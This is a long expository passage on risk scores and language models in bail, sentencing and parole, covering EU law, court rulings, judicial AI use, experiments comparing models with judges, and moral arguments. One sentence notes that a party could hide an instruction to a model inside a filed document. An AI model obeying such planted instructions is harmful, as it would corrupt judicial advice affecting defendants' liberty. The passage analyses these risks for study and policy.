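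None of these high-risk duties binds anyone yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but that July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to the standards bodies, which had twice missed their deadlines for technical standards that developers could follow to show that they comply. The bodies published a standard on quality management in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Under the 2024 text, public authorities had until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply.

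The EU AI Act may not cover some of the simplest tools. It applies only to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and guidelines the European Commission issued in February 2025 exclude some long-established methods, including certain uses of linear and logistic regression. Many points tables are built with these methods. A prison service could therefore argue that an old weighted sum is exempt but a random forest that does the same job is not, even though a prisoner can lose parole because of either.

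### When a score counts as the decision

EU data protection law applies whether or not a tool counts as AI. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Having a person sign off on the result once seemed an easy way to avoid this rule.

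In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would be properly answerable, because the bank wouldn't know how the score was calculated and the agency wouldn't have made a decision.

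The GDPR largely leaves criminal justice to a separate directive on law enforcement, so SCHUFA doesn't apply there directly. Article 11 of that directive similarly bans solely automated decisions that seriously harm a person, unless the law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. If the court read "solely" there as it did in SCHUFA, a parole board that nearly always followed a score could be making automated decisions even though its members voted on every case. A challenge to the Dane County judge's decisions would be much weaker, because the judge agreed with the PSA nearly as often without the printout as with it. Agreement alone doesn't show reliance, so a court would need to know what the judge would have done without the score.

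In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that a person facing an automated decision is entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company used their data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

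## Using language models to advise judges

An official can explain a points table like the PSA's to a defendant line by line. A language model is an AI system that is trained on text and can answer questions and draft documents. It will also explain its answer when asked, but that explanation may have little to do with how it reached the answer.

The PSA uses nine facts about the invented shoplifter in the earlier example to produce his scores of 4 and 5, and anyone who enters the same facts gets the same scores. A judge could instead give a language model the man's whole file and ask whether to release him. The model might pick up a letter showing that the prosecutor dropped his pending charge last week, which the PSA would miss until someone corrected the record. It might also favour release if asked whether he would be safe at home, but detention if asked whether there was any reason to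 hold him.

Usually no one has measured how often a language model's advice to judges is wrong. To do so, researchers must ask the same version of a model the same question about many defendants, then wait to see what the defendants do. Companies replace their models so often that the version tested may be gone before a two-year follow-up ends. Researchers can use old cases instead, but only if neither the case file nor the model's training text reveals what happened next.

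The risk of using a language model depends on what the judge asks it for. A judge can check a summary against the file and a citation against a law library. Draft reasons for a decision are harder to check because they can be well written and still wrong. A recommendation to detain someone is the riskiest output, since it combines a forecast with a value judgement and the judge has nothing to check it against.

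### How many judges use them

In September 2023 Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal publicly described using generative AI to help draft judgments, which Avery (2026) treats as a sign that AI was already part of legal decision-making. The best American figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025. Of the 112 who replied, about 62% had used an AI tool in their work, but only 22% used one weekly or daily. They used the AI features of legal databases such as Westlaw more than general chatbots. The most common task was legal research (30%), followed by reviewing documents (16%).

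The low response rate makes the 62% uncertain. The true share in the sample could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the 390 judges who did not respond used AI, to 91%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but judges with strong views on AI may have been more willing to answer. Also, 31 of the 112 respondents were bankruptcy judges, and the survey did not cover state courts, which handle most American bail and sentencing.

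About a third of the judges allowed their staff to use AI. A fifth formally banned it, 18% discouraged it without banning it, and 24% had no official policy. Nearly half said their court's administrators had offered no training.

### Finding and summarising material

Federal judges have also been trying AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). One magistrate judge in Florida used an AI tool during a hearing to research a point that had just come up.

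Errors in research done with a language model can reach a published ruling. In June 2025 the chambers of Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, released a decision in a securities case after a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research. Neals later wrote to the head of the federal courts' administrative office that the intern had acted without permission and that he withdrew the decision as soon as his chambers learned of the problem. The litigants had spotted the errors, which a defendant at a five-minute bail hearing would have much less chance of doing.

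It is harder for a judge to notice what a language model leaves out than what it makes up. A judge can look up a citation and find that it doesn't exist, but if a summary omits the defendant's job, nothing in the summary shows that it is missing. A party could also hide an instruction to the model in a document it files, a problem that doesn't arise with points tables.

The case file may already contain a language model's mistakes when it reaches the court. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 tasks that police in England and Wales could give to language models, some of which are already being tested. One is turning a recorded interview into a witness statement, which Hertfordshire's police have tried. If the model adds a detail that the witness never mentioned, a weak case may look strong enough to charge, or a truthful witness may look unreliable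 when the defence notices the addition. Another task is filling in a risk assessment form from an interview, where a model could enter wrong information into an otherwise sound scoring tool.

### Drafting the reasons

Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, withdrew an order in 2025 after a law clerk used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft it. The order blocked a state law on teaching about diversity. According to The Washington Times (2025), the order quoted text that was not in the law and treated people who weren't parties to the case as litigants. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that an early draft had gone onto the public docket before the usual review. Judge Neals also said that his draft had skipped review. FedScoop reports that he has since put his chambers' unwritten AI policy in writing.

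Both judges reasonably blamed a missed check, but a check has to catch bad reasoning as well as false citations. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) gave models the entrance exam for the Polish chamber that hears public procurement appeals. The examiners found that rulings written by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, looked professional at first glance but did not hold up on close reading. A busy judge may therefore miss the flaws in such a ruling.

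A model can also write convincing reasons for a bad decision. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, describes a 2026 lecture in which the law professor Eric Posner said it was unclear whether the reasons a model gives actually produced its answer. Human judges can have the same weakness. A judge who asks a model for reasons to detain a defendant could also ask for reasons to release him. If both drafts are equally convincing, they give the judge little help in deciding whether to detain him.

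### Models compared with sitting judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Changing GPT-4o's instructions did not make it decide more like the judges. The human result is less certain than the model's because only about eight judges decided each version.

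Posner's lecture described a second experiment, about which state's or country's law should apply to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and without error. This is an advantage where a rule settles the answer, but it is less useful at sentencing, where no rule states how much mercy to show.

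Language models are more consistent on some kinds of legal questions than others. According to Harvard Law School, Carissa Chen put 100 questions about the historical meaning of legal texts to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries. She found that a model could change its answer to the same question within months. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), by contrast, found that models from different companies agreed with each other more than people did, even when the researchers varied the settings and wording.

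These studies addressed different questions, so both results may be right. But agreement between models doesn't show that they are correct. If every court in a state relied on models that rated the same kind of harmless defendant as dangerous, the courts would all detain those defendants, and there would be no releases to reveal the mistake.

### Recommending bail, sentence or release

Few experiments have tested language models on anything close to a decision about liberty. In the randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested what would have happened if Llama 3, an open model from 2024, had replaced the judge. They gave it 12 facts about each defendant, drawn from the PSA's inputs, and asked it to choose cash bail or release and then explain its choice. Llama 3 would have imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge did, for men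 and women and for white and non-white defendants. It made more mistakes overall and did not clearly miss fewer people who went on to misbehave.

This was a hard test for Llama 3, which had only the 12 facts about each case, while the judge knew much more. Its instructions were to require bail if the risks were "too high" but gave no cut-off, which may account for some of its harshness. Its explanations were also of little use as evidence of its reasoning, because it had to answer 0 or 1 before writing any reasons.

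*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) tested whether a language model's general knowledge could improve predictions of rearrest, using records of 1,003 people arrested on drug-related charges in Washington, DC, in 2002 and 2003. When asked whether each person would reoffend, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, predicted that nobody would.

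The researchers then showed GPT-4o mini two people at a time and asked which was more likely to reoffend. They asked about each pair in both orders because GPT-4o mini was slightly more likely to pick whoever came first. They made nearly 100,000 comparisons, all between people whom a statistical model had rated about equally risky, and counted how often GPT-4o mini picked each person.

The count added nothing to the facts already on record. GPT-4o mini relied mostly on criminal history, which often predicts reoffending but didn't in this group. None of the recorded facts predicted rearrest well, so any method had little useful information to draw on.

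*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026), a study by a high school student in New Jersey, tested five models from 2025 for cognitive biases seen in people. In one case, the models decided how much a company should pay for discriminating against its staff, and only the company's prestige varied. In another, they sentenced either a doctor or a receptionist who had stolen from patients. In a third, they rated the likelihood of a death sentence from 1 to 10 after testimony from an expert at either Yale or Ohio State University. The table gives the average effect of each change. A negative figure means that the doctor got a shorter sentence than the receptionist.

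| | Award against the prestigious company, relative to the ordinary one | Extra sentence for the doctor | Rise in death-sentence rating with the Ohio State expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 2.0 times | 2 months | 0.3 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 1.6 times | −1 month | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.1 times | 13 months | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.0 times | No valid answer | No valid answer |
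| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0 times | −3 months | 0.1 |
| People in earlier studies | 3.0 times | 8 months | 1.5 |

Most of the models seem less influenced by prestige than people are, although the human figures come from separate studies of other cases. The models were no better than people at setting aside sympathy for victims. Liu asked them to rate a student's moral character on a nine-point scale, and they rated her 0.5 to 1.9 points higher if a classmate had broken her iPad, compared with 0.5 points higher for people. Because this test measured sympathy rather than sentencing, it only hints at what a model might do in court.

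The answers also varied widely between runs. Liu ran each version about ten times, and Gemini's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. If each version had ten answers, removing the largest award would cut Gemini's ratio in the table from about 3 to about 1.9. Ratings of the chance of a death sentence ranged from 3 to 9. Liu concludes that the models vary too much for courts to rely on them yet. A judge who asks only once sees one confident answer and can't tell how much the next would differ.

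A model's answer may also depend on the role it is assigned. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had models act as jurors with different backgrounds and beliefs. Early impressions tended to stick, an emotional statement from the defendant could help or backfire, and the jurors' assigned ideology influenced their decisions. This suggests that a line of instructions the defendant never sees could affect the outcome. Because the study assigned the profiles, its results don't reveal a model's default politics.

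### Which findings still apply

Companies have since replaced nearly all of these models with much more capable ones. The Llama 3 result is now out of date, and GPT-4o mini's blanket prediction and the poor Polish exam papers probably are too. False citations should also become rarer, and ordinary software can check whether a case exists. The biases in Liu's table could easily differ in size in a model released this autumn.

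Other problems depend less on how capable the model is. A better model can't extract much more from a short list of facts that barely predict rearrest. It may do better with a full file, for instance by noticing that a defendant missed court because he was in hospital. But none of these experiments gave a model the complete file of a real bail or parole case and compared its advice with what the person later did. Until someone does that with a current model, claims that it predicts better or worse than a judge are guesses.

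### What courts permit

In July 2025 the Administrative Office of the US Courts issued interim guidance that allows federal judges and staff to use AI but warns them not to delegate decisions to it. Individual courts can set their own policies. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the judiciary's project to write formal rules has stalled over the burden on litigators and the definition of AI, and that officials are close to shelving it.

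The judiciary's guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, accepts AI for summarising text and for administrative work. It advises against using AI for legal analysis, or for legal research that the judge can't verify independently. The two systems differ most on legal research, which is the most common use among the American judges in the survey. In India, the High Court of Kerala went further in July 2025, telling its district courts not to use AI to reach any finding, order or judgment. UNESCO's guidelines for courts, published in December 2025, don't automatically apply to any court, but they call for human oversight and a way for people to contest decisions made with AI.

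All four documents leave the decision to the judge. That rules out a model that sentences people by itself, but it doesn't prevent a judge from adopting a model's recommendation. Kerala's ban comes closest to preventing this, though it would be difficult to enforce against a judge who consults a chatbot at home. In the European Union, the AI Act classes systems that help judges research and apply the law as high-risk, so the postponed duties will apply to them too.

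### Help for the defence

Defence lawyers can use the same technology to look for people whose sentences are too long or who may have suffered discrimination. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants challenge a charge or sentence with statistics showing that prosecutors or courts in their county treated similar people of another race less harshly. Gathering that evidence normally takes weeks or months and costs thousands of dollars. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) describes Redo.io, a free platform Komarla founded that produces the evidence in about an hour from 95,000 state prison records.

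Redo.io uses ordinary software, not a language model, to calculate disparities, because general-purpose models often get statistics wrong. A lawyer first chooses which cases to compare, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini writes the report after the software has done the calculation. For example, a lawyer could compare people in prison for robbery and count how many got extra time for having a gun.

| | Extra time for a gun | No extra time | Total |
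|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| White defendants | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The relative risk is 30% ÷ 15%, or 2, so Black defendants were twice as likely to get the extra time. The odds ratio is (60 × 85) ÷ (140 × 15), or 2.4. Reporting the odds ratio as "2.4 times as likely" would be wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk runs from about 1.2 to 3.3, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the disparity is uncertain.

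Komarla had people with university training in statistics score 30 of the reports from 0 to 1. The reports averaged 0.80 for explaining confidence intervals but only 0.61 for explaining sample size, which matters a great deal in a small county. The instructions to GPT-5 mini are also seriously flawed because they tell it to attribute disparities to systemic causes, although the table can't show the cause. A lawyer should remove that instruction before taking a report to court.

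The speed also creates a risk of false alarms. If a lawyer tried 20 independent comparisons in a county with no real disparity, there would be a 64% chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level. The chance would be lower if the groups overlapped, but a court should still ask how many comparisons the lawyer ran. The data also omit everyone who avoided prison. If judges gave probation to white robbers more often than to Black ones, the comparison would miss that disparity.

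A state committee found only three cases in which a California trial court had heard evidence on a statistical claim and ruled on its substance. Two of the claims failed because the courts rejected the expert's method and criticised the defence for not naming people who had faced lesser charges for similar conduct. Better writing would not have fixed either problem. Redo.io's search for similar cases might be more useful because it can find those people. It can also help lawyers spot prisoners who qualify for a shorter sentence under later reforms. The search compares cases numerically and doesn't need a language model.

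Mistakes here usually do less harm than a mistaken recommendation to detain. A false lead wastes a lawyer's time, and a prosecutor has an incentive to challenge a bad claim. But a prisoner without a lawyer could lose a good case by filing a bad report, so someone trained in statistics should check the report first.

### Checks before a model's view affects anyone's liberty

A court that wants a language model's advice on bail, sentencing or release should start by fixing the model version, the instructions and the documents the model will read. If judges can type in whatever they like, there is no single system to test. The court should store every question and answer, and repeat the tests whenever the developer changes the model.

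It should then run the system on past cases without letting the answers influence anyone. For people whom judges released, it can compare the model's advice with what those people went on to do, using the same error rates and group comparisons as for any risk score. It should also compare the model with a simple points table, and prefer the table if the table does as well.

The court can next test whether irrelevant changes alter the advice. It can reword the question, change the defendant's name or occupation, and shuffle the evidence, since the order of evidence can influence human judges. Wills and other researchers have tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 for this order effect in simplified criminal cases. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another test, in which one model writes arguments for a party and a second model acts as the judge. A court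 could use it to check whether the advice is less favorable to a defendant with a worse lawyer when the facts are the same.

Suppose rewording the question changes the model's advice for 80 of 1,000 defendants. The court could give the judge no recommendation in those 80 cases, or follow Singh and Castillo's approach to doubtful prison scores and show only the most lenient answer. Cost should not stop a court from running this test, since Lowe and colleagues paid about $6 for their nearly 100,000 comparisons.

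*An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) calls for a secure test environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could try the newest models. It would be a suitable place to run the tests above and would keep confidential files out of public chatbots. A vendor's demonstration can't replace it, because the vendor chooses the cases.

If the system passes, the court should introduce it in a randomised trial, as Dane County did with the PSA. Judges should write down a provisional decision before they see the advice, which would show how often the advice changes a decision and limit automation bias somewhat. Before the hearing, the defence should get the question put to the model, its full answer and the documents behind it, with a page reference for every factual claim. A lawyer who finds that the model relied on a dropped charge can then point this out before the judge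 decides whether to release the client.

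## Weighing the moral arguments for and against AI assistance

Suppose a court has an accurate tool, publishes its weights, tests it every year and gives the defence the full report before each hearing. It still has to decide whether a forecast is a proper reason to take away someone's freedom. That depends partly on whether the court is locking a person up because he deserves it for a crime he committed, or to prevent crimes he might commit.

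An argument about risk scores can hold for one decision and fail for another, because the decisions rest on different grounds. Before trial, a court can detain a defendant only for prevention, not punishment, because he has not been convicted. A sentence usually rests on both grounds. A parole board mostly considers prevention, within a sentence that a judge has already set. An offer of housing or drug treatment needs neither ground, as long as the person is free to refuse it.

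### Judges predict anyway

The most common defence of risk scores is that judges have to predict defendants' behaviour even without them. A judge setting bail must estimate whether the defendant will miss court or commit a crime, and a well-tested score is usually at least as accurate as the judge's own estimate. On this view, a court that accepts the judge's estimate has no good reason to refuse the score.

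In *Preventive Justice*, Slobogin (2021) makes a similar case against relying on experts' impressions. A psychologist who has interviewed the defendant may be using the same stereotypes that a formula uses, and less accurately, even though the psychologist seems to be describing him as an individual.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) treats the unaided human decision as the constitutional and procedural baseline in criminal justice, so anyone who wants to add an algorithm must justify it. On that view, showing that the algorithm performs as well as a judge is not enough. The court also needs to compare judges who see the score with judges who don't. The Dane County trial compared them and found no clear improvement.

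The argument is much weaker at sentencing, because judges could decide sentences without predicting reoffending. If it is wrong to add a year to someone's sentence because of a prediction, a more accurate prediction doesn't make it right. It is also unclear what makes one sentence better than another, whereas a bail court can at least count missed hearings. *Artificial intelligence at sentencing* (2025) argues that the most obvious ways of comparing algorithms with judges fail, and that the plausible ones depend on a theory of how to distribute punishment that philosophers have not yet worked out.

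*Distorted Conceptions of Punishment* (2019) raises a different objection, that sentencing tools change what people mean by terms such as "dangerousness" and "rehabilitation". A judge who once called a man dangerous because he had threatened a witness might come to mean that the man scored 9 out of 10 on a risk tool. This could well happen over time, though it is hard to measure, and it should happen less where judges ignore the scores.

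### Treating like cases alike

The idea that similar cases deserve similar treatment goes back to Aristotle, according to Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka's *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction* (2026). Courts often treat similar cases differently. In Harris County, two magistrates reached the same result in similar bail cases only about 55% of the time. A formula gives the same score to everyone with the same recorded facts, so using one could make a court more consistent. In *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Jesper Ryberg examines whether machine learning could reduce such differences between judges at sentencing.

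It is difficult to decide which cases are alike. Two men who commit the same burglary together, with the same record, may be equally to blame but have different risk scores because one is 20 and the other 45. A judge who considers only blame would treat their cases as alike, while a judge who relies on the scores would not. Manchanda and colleagues connect this problem to an old legal debate about rules, which are predictable, and standards, which leave room for individual circumstances. They argue that courts will always need people who can step in when a formula or its data are wrong.

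A legislature could also reduce differences between judges without predicting what anyone will do. It could adopt a sentencing table based only on the offence and the offender's record, or a rule that releases everyone charged with certain offences until trial. Consistency is therefore a good reason to adopt some shared rule, but only a weak reason to use a risk score.

### Jailing fewer people

Detained people can lose their jobs, their homes and time with their children, so a court should jail as few people as it can for a given level of safety. A more accurate ranking of defendants by risk would let it jail fewer, so it should use one. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, add that in the New York simulation the largest benefits would go to African-American and Hispanic people, who made up nine of every ten jail inmates.

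Slobogin extends the argument to prisons. He cites researchers who studied prisoners in three states and estimated that roughly half could go free if danger to the community were the only reason to keep them. He also argues that politicians and voters won't accept large reductions in prison populations without reasonable assurance that most of the people released won't commit serious crimes, and that risk scores can help provide that assurance.

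This argument about consequences depends on whose interests count. In *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests*, Bracanović (2025) applies to these tools the philosopher Peter Singer's principle that similar interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them. By that principle, a defendant's month of freedom counts as much as anyone else's, and so does a victim's interest in not being attacked. In the earlier example of rare violence, a court would therefore have to show that preventing one arrest for a violent crime is worth about eight needless detentions.

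A better ranking also doesn't make a court release anyone. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, an explainer on these tools, cites a Human Rights Watch finding from Santa Cruz County, California, where judges followed 84% of recommendations to detain but only 47% of recommendations to release. In nearby Alameda County, judges set bail for three-quarters of the defendants labelled low risk. The argument therefore supports requiring release below a certain score much more than it supports giving judges a score and hoping they release more people.

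### Inspecting and correcting a rule

A court can only correct discrimination that someone has found. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that discrimination is easier to find in a formula than in a judge's decisions. An investigator can change one fact about a defendant, run the formula again and see whether the score changes. A judge asked whether the decision would have been different for a white defendant might lie or might not know.

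"Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" distinguishes the formula that scores people from the procedure that builds it. If Black defendants get higher scores, an investigator can check whether the gap comes from the outcome the developers chose, the cases they trained on or the facts they included. It may also come from differences that predate the tool. No one can separate these causes in a judge's own reasoning.

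The benefits depend on agencies preserving the training data and every part of the system, and letting others examine them. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without these safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Outsiders can inspect the PSA's scoring rules but not COMPAS's formula.

Being able to inspect a formula is more useful to an auditor than to a defendant. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that no purely statistical test can show that a formula treated someone unfairly because they belong to a group. A 22-year-old Black woman with a pending charge belongs to many groups at once, and the error rate for any one of them doesn't explain her score. But an auditor who finds a problem in the formula can fix it for every later defendant. This is the strongest general advantage of a published score, and it holds for all four kinds of decision.

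### Punishing people for what they did

Retributivists hold that punishment should depend on what the offender deserves. Slobogin quotes a well-known retributivist, Andrew von Hirsch, who argues that punishment condemns a person for doing wrong, and nobody deserves condemnation for a wrong they haven't committed. On this view, a longer sentence based on risk is undeserved because it punishes someone partly for a future crime that may never happen.

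The US Supreme Court expressed a similar view in *Buck v. Davis* (2017), a death penalty case in which race had been presented as evidence of future danger. The Court wrote, "Our law punishes people for what they do, not who they are." Slobogin reads the ruling narrowly, as a ban on using race, because the Court has long allowed sentences based on risk.

He makes two replies to von Hirsch. First, he argues that blame and risk are separate questions, so a fact can matter to one without mattering to the other. Second, he compares risk factors to circumstantial evidence. A jury may convict a man partly because he was near the scene, although being there is not a crime. Similarly, being young or unemployed is only evidence about what someone will choose to do, not what the court punishes.

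The comparison is flawed because a sentencing judge can act on much less certainty than a jury can. A jury must be sure beyond reasonable doubt that a man committed the crime, so it would have to acquit him if it thought he was only 30% likely to be guilty. A judge who uses a score to estimate whether he will commit another crime may add prison time on a 30% chance.

Slobogin's proposal is stronger than his analogy. Under what he calls preventive justice, what an offender deserves sets a range of sentences, say two to five years for a burglary. The state must release the prisoner after two years unless a validated tool shows a high risk of violent crime, and must release him after five years regardless. As a result, nobody serves more than he deserves, and most people serve the minimum.

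Whether this answers von Hirsch depends on how precisely desert determines a sentence. If any sentence from two to five years would be deserved, the burglar who serves five has no complaint that his punishment is excessive. If he deserves about three years, two of his five years are for prevention alone. He can also complain that an equally guilty burglar was released three years earlier. A narrower range fits better with desert but gives the score less influence over the sentence.

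None of this applies directly to bail. The Supreme Court accepted in *United States v. Salerno* (1987) that the government may detain people before trial because they are dangerous. A retributivist could still object that detention feels the same as punishment to the person in jail, but its legal basis is different, and a judge who ignored risk when deciding bail would have almost nothing left to consider.

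### Being judged as an individual

Another objection is that punishing people on the basis of predictions fails to respect them as individuals. In *Beyond "Fairness"*, Sabera (2025) builds on the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson's account of treating people as individuals. Sabera argues that a court must treat a person's past decisions as their own and recognise that they can reflect on their desires and choose differently in future. Punishment based on predictions does neither, Sabera argues, because it punishes people more for something other than their own acts and assumes that they won't control themselves.

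Renee Jorgensen, another philosopher, understands the right differently. As Sabera describes her view, courts may use predictions if they can justify them to the people affected. To be justifiable, the predictions must rest on factors within a person's control, be open enough for the public to criticise, and bring the person benefits that outweigh any extra burden. Sabera replies that what people control is hard to separate from their circumstances. For example, COMPAS includes questions about friends and about feeling discouraged, and someone who grew up where many people get arrested is more likely to have friends with a record.

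Courts may still sometimes use statistics about other people. Eidelson himself allows statistical evidence that reflects a person's own choices and leaves room for new ones. A judge without a risk tool also generalises from other defendants. A 30% risk is compatible with the defendant being able to choose, since 70 of every 100 people with that score avoid arrest. The court shows a lack of respect through how it uses the score, particularly if the score can't change. A prisoner who has finished treatment and learned a trade but still has the same score has good reason to feel that nothing he does will count.

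This objection is therefore strongest against a parole rule like Louisiana's. It is weaker at a bail hearing where the defence can present new facts before the judge decides.

Sabera also considers why a state may detain a dangerous person before any crime but may not punish on a forecast. Sabera answers that detention can be justified in rare cases if it responds to something the person has done, such as preparing an armed robbery, which many legal systems already treat as a crime. This would let a court hold a defendant who had threatened a witness but not one who merely had a high risk score. The distinction is attractive, but Sabera defends it by calling the threat of grave harm a form of desert, which greatly broadens the idea of desert.

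### Penalising circumstances

Sonja Starr, a law professor, has argued that the US Constitution bars risk tools from using poverty or stand-ins for it, such as unemployment and where someone lives. According to Slobogin, she relies mainly on *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983), in which the Supreme Court said that locking someone up for failing to pay a fine could amount to punishing him for being poor. Slobogin answers that no court has extended the ruling to risk factors. *Bearden* itself let judges consider employment and finances when first setting a sentence, and forbade only imprisonment based solely on poverty.

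The moral argument doesn't depend on the law. *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* (Dancy, 2026) argues that punishment should respond to how people behave when they have real options and the knowledge and resources to pursue them. Some tools raise a person's risk score for things that happened to them, such as financial stress, parental neglect or domestic violence. Dancy concludes that the case for limiting which facts can influence decisions about punishment is powerful.

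Suppose two men commit the same burglary and have the same record. One grew up with both parents, and the tool gives him a 30% risk. The other's parents abandoned him, and his risk is 38%. If the court's cut-off is 35%, only the second man gets the longer sentence. A judge thinking about blame might have been more lenient towards him because his parents abandoned him. The example is somewhat realistic, because Slobogin notes that the VRAG, a tool for predicting violence, counts whether a person's parents were at home until he was 16.

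One possible defence of basing punishment on risk scores is that risk reflects character, which people form partly through their own choices about friends, work and drink. That may be true of some risk, but the score combines what a person chose with what happened to him. A court that wanted to punish him only for his choices could not tell from the score how much they contributed.

The practical objection to removing these facts is that the tool becomes less accurate. Slobogin expects a substantial loss if developers remove everything except criminal history. But removing a few facts may reduce accuracy only slightly. Virginia dropped employment and marital status from its sentencing tool in 2013 because they barely improved its predictions. Such changes have a limited effect, since a person's arrest record also partly reflects where he lives.

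There is a good reason to ask defendants whether they are homeless when the purpose is to offer services, because a housing programme needs to know whom to help. But their answers could do harm if they reached the sentencing judge. In Skeem and colleagues' experiment, risk information made judges about 15 percentage points more likely to imprison a relatively poor defendant.

### Projecting past injustice forward

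Past cases reflect unequal policing and social conditions, and a tool built on them projects their patterns into the future. Using it to decide whom to lock up therefore extends the injustice. The Appeal quotes law professor Sandra Mayson on the role of social conditions: "Crime rates are a manifestation of deeper forces."

Punishment can also increase the risk that a tool later measures. *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2017) describes a "ratchet effect" on groups that score highly, because prison weakens family ties and makes it harder to find work. Suppose 1,000 people have a 30% risk of rearrest, and a court jails them all for several months because it considers that high. If losing jobs and homes raises their risk to 36%, police will later arrest about 360 of them instead of 300. A developer updating the tool with this data would raise the scores of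 similar people. Bernard Harcourt, whom Sabera cites, argues that actuarial punishment fails even to prevent crime.

Slobogin replies that two problems need different answers. One arises where the police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, so the tool overstates their risk. Mayson, who practised law in New Orleans, recalled that three arrests there meant little for a Black defendant but were "really bad news" for a white one. Slobogin would correct the overstatement by predicting only violent crime, for which he thinks arrests and convictions are less distorted by race, or by giving the same arrest less weight for Black defendants. American courts might well reject the second remedy because it classifies people by race.

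The other problem is that poverty and discrimination cause real differences in crime rates. Slobogin argues that if it is unjust to predict crime from conditions that society created, it is also unjust to punish people for crimes that those conditions produced, and the objection becomes an argument against most of criminal justice. Some critics accept that conclusion. A more moderate reply is that convicting someone at least requires proof that he broke the law, whereas a risk score can extend his time in prison because of conditions he may yet overcome.

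### Who answers for the decision

When a score contributes to a wrongful detention, each party can blame another. The developer can say it only estimated the risk, the county that it only wrote the table of recommendations, and the judge that they only followed the table. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) calls arrangements in which responsibility gets lost like this "ethics sinks" and argues that they undermine an institution's legitimacy.

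The related argument about reasons is that a court owes the people it locks up an explanation from someone who can answer for it. A formula can't answer for anything, so a judge who only passes on its result has not given that explanation. The same paper cites Sparrow and Flenady's view that giving reasons can itself be a moral act. The argument applies more strongly to a language model, which can write the whole explanation for a judge to sign.

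Judges have long relied on other people's work, including psychiatric reports and probation officers' advice, while remaining responsible for the decision. They can use a risk score in the same way. A judge might tell a defendant: "About 30 in 100 people with your record are arrested again. I have considered your new job, but I am still setting these conditions because you contacted the witness." The defendant then knows who made the decision and what to dispute on appeal. The judge would explain much less by saying only that the score was too high.

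The other people involved should each answer for their own part: the developer for the formula, the county for the cut-offs, and whoever entered the data for a wrong date of birth. This is easier to arrange for a points table than for a language model, whose makers may not be able to explain a particular answer.

Some evidence suggests that people mind scores less once they understand them. Slobogin describes a study in which members of the public at first preferred an expert's judgement to a formula. They switched to the formula when told it was more accurate, and preferred it more strongly when they could see its factors. But the participants weren't facing jail, and people can accept a procedure that still fails to give defendants the explanation they are owed.

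### Predicting harm instead of reducing it

Barabas and colleagues think the debate over accuracy and bias overlooks the purpose of risk assessment, which is to reduce harm. A formula that predicts who is likely to be arrested doesn't show what would prevent the arrest, so they argue that effort should go into finding causes and testing what works. They apply this even to bail, which many people see as a pure forecasting task, because the judge's decision is an intervention with its own effects. They cite research finding that high bail, which often leads to detention, increases reoffending in the long term.

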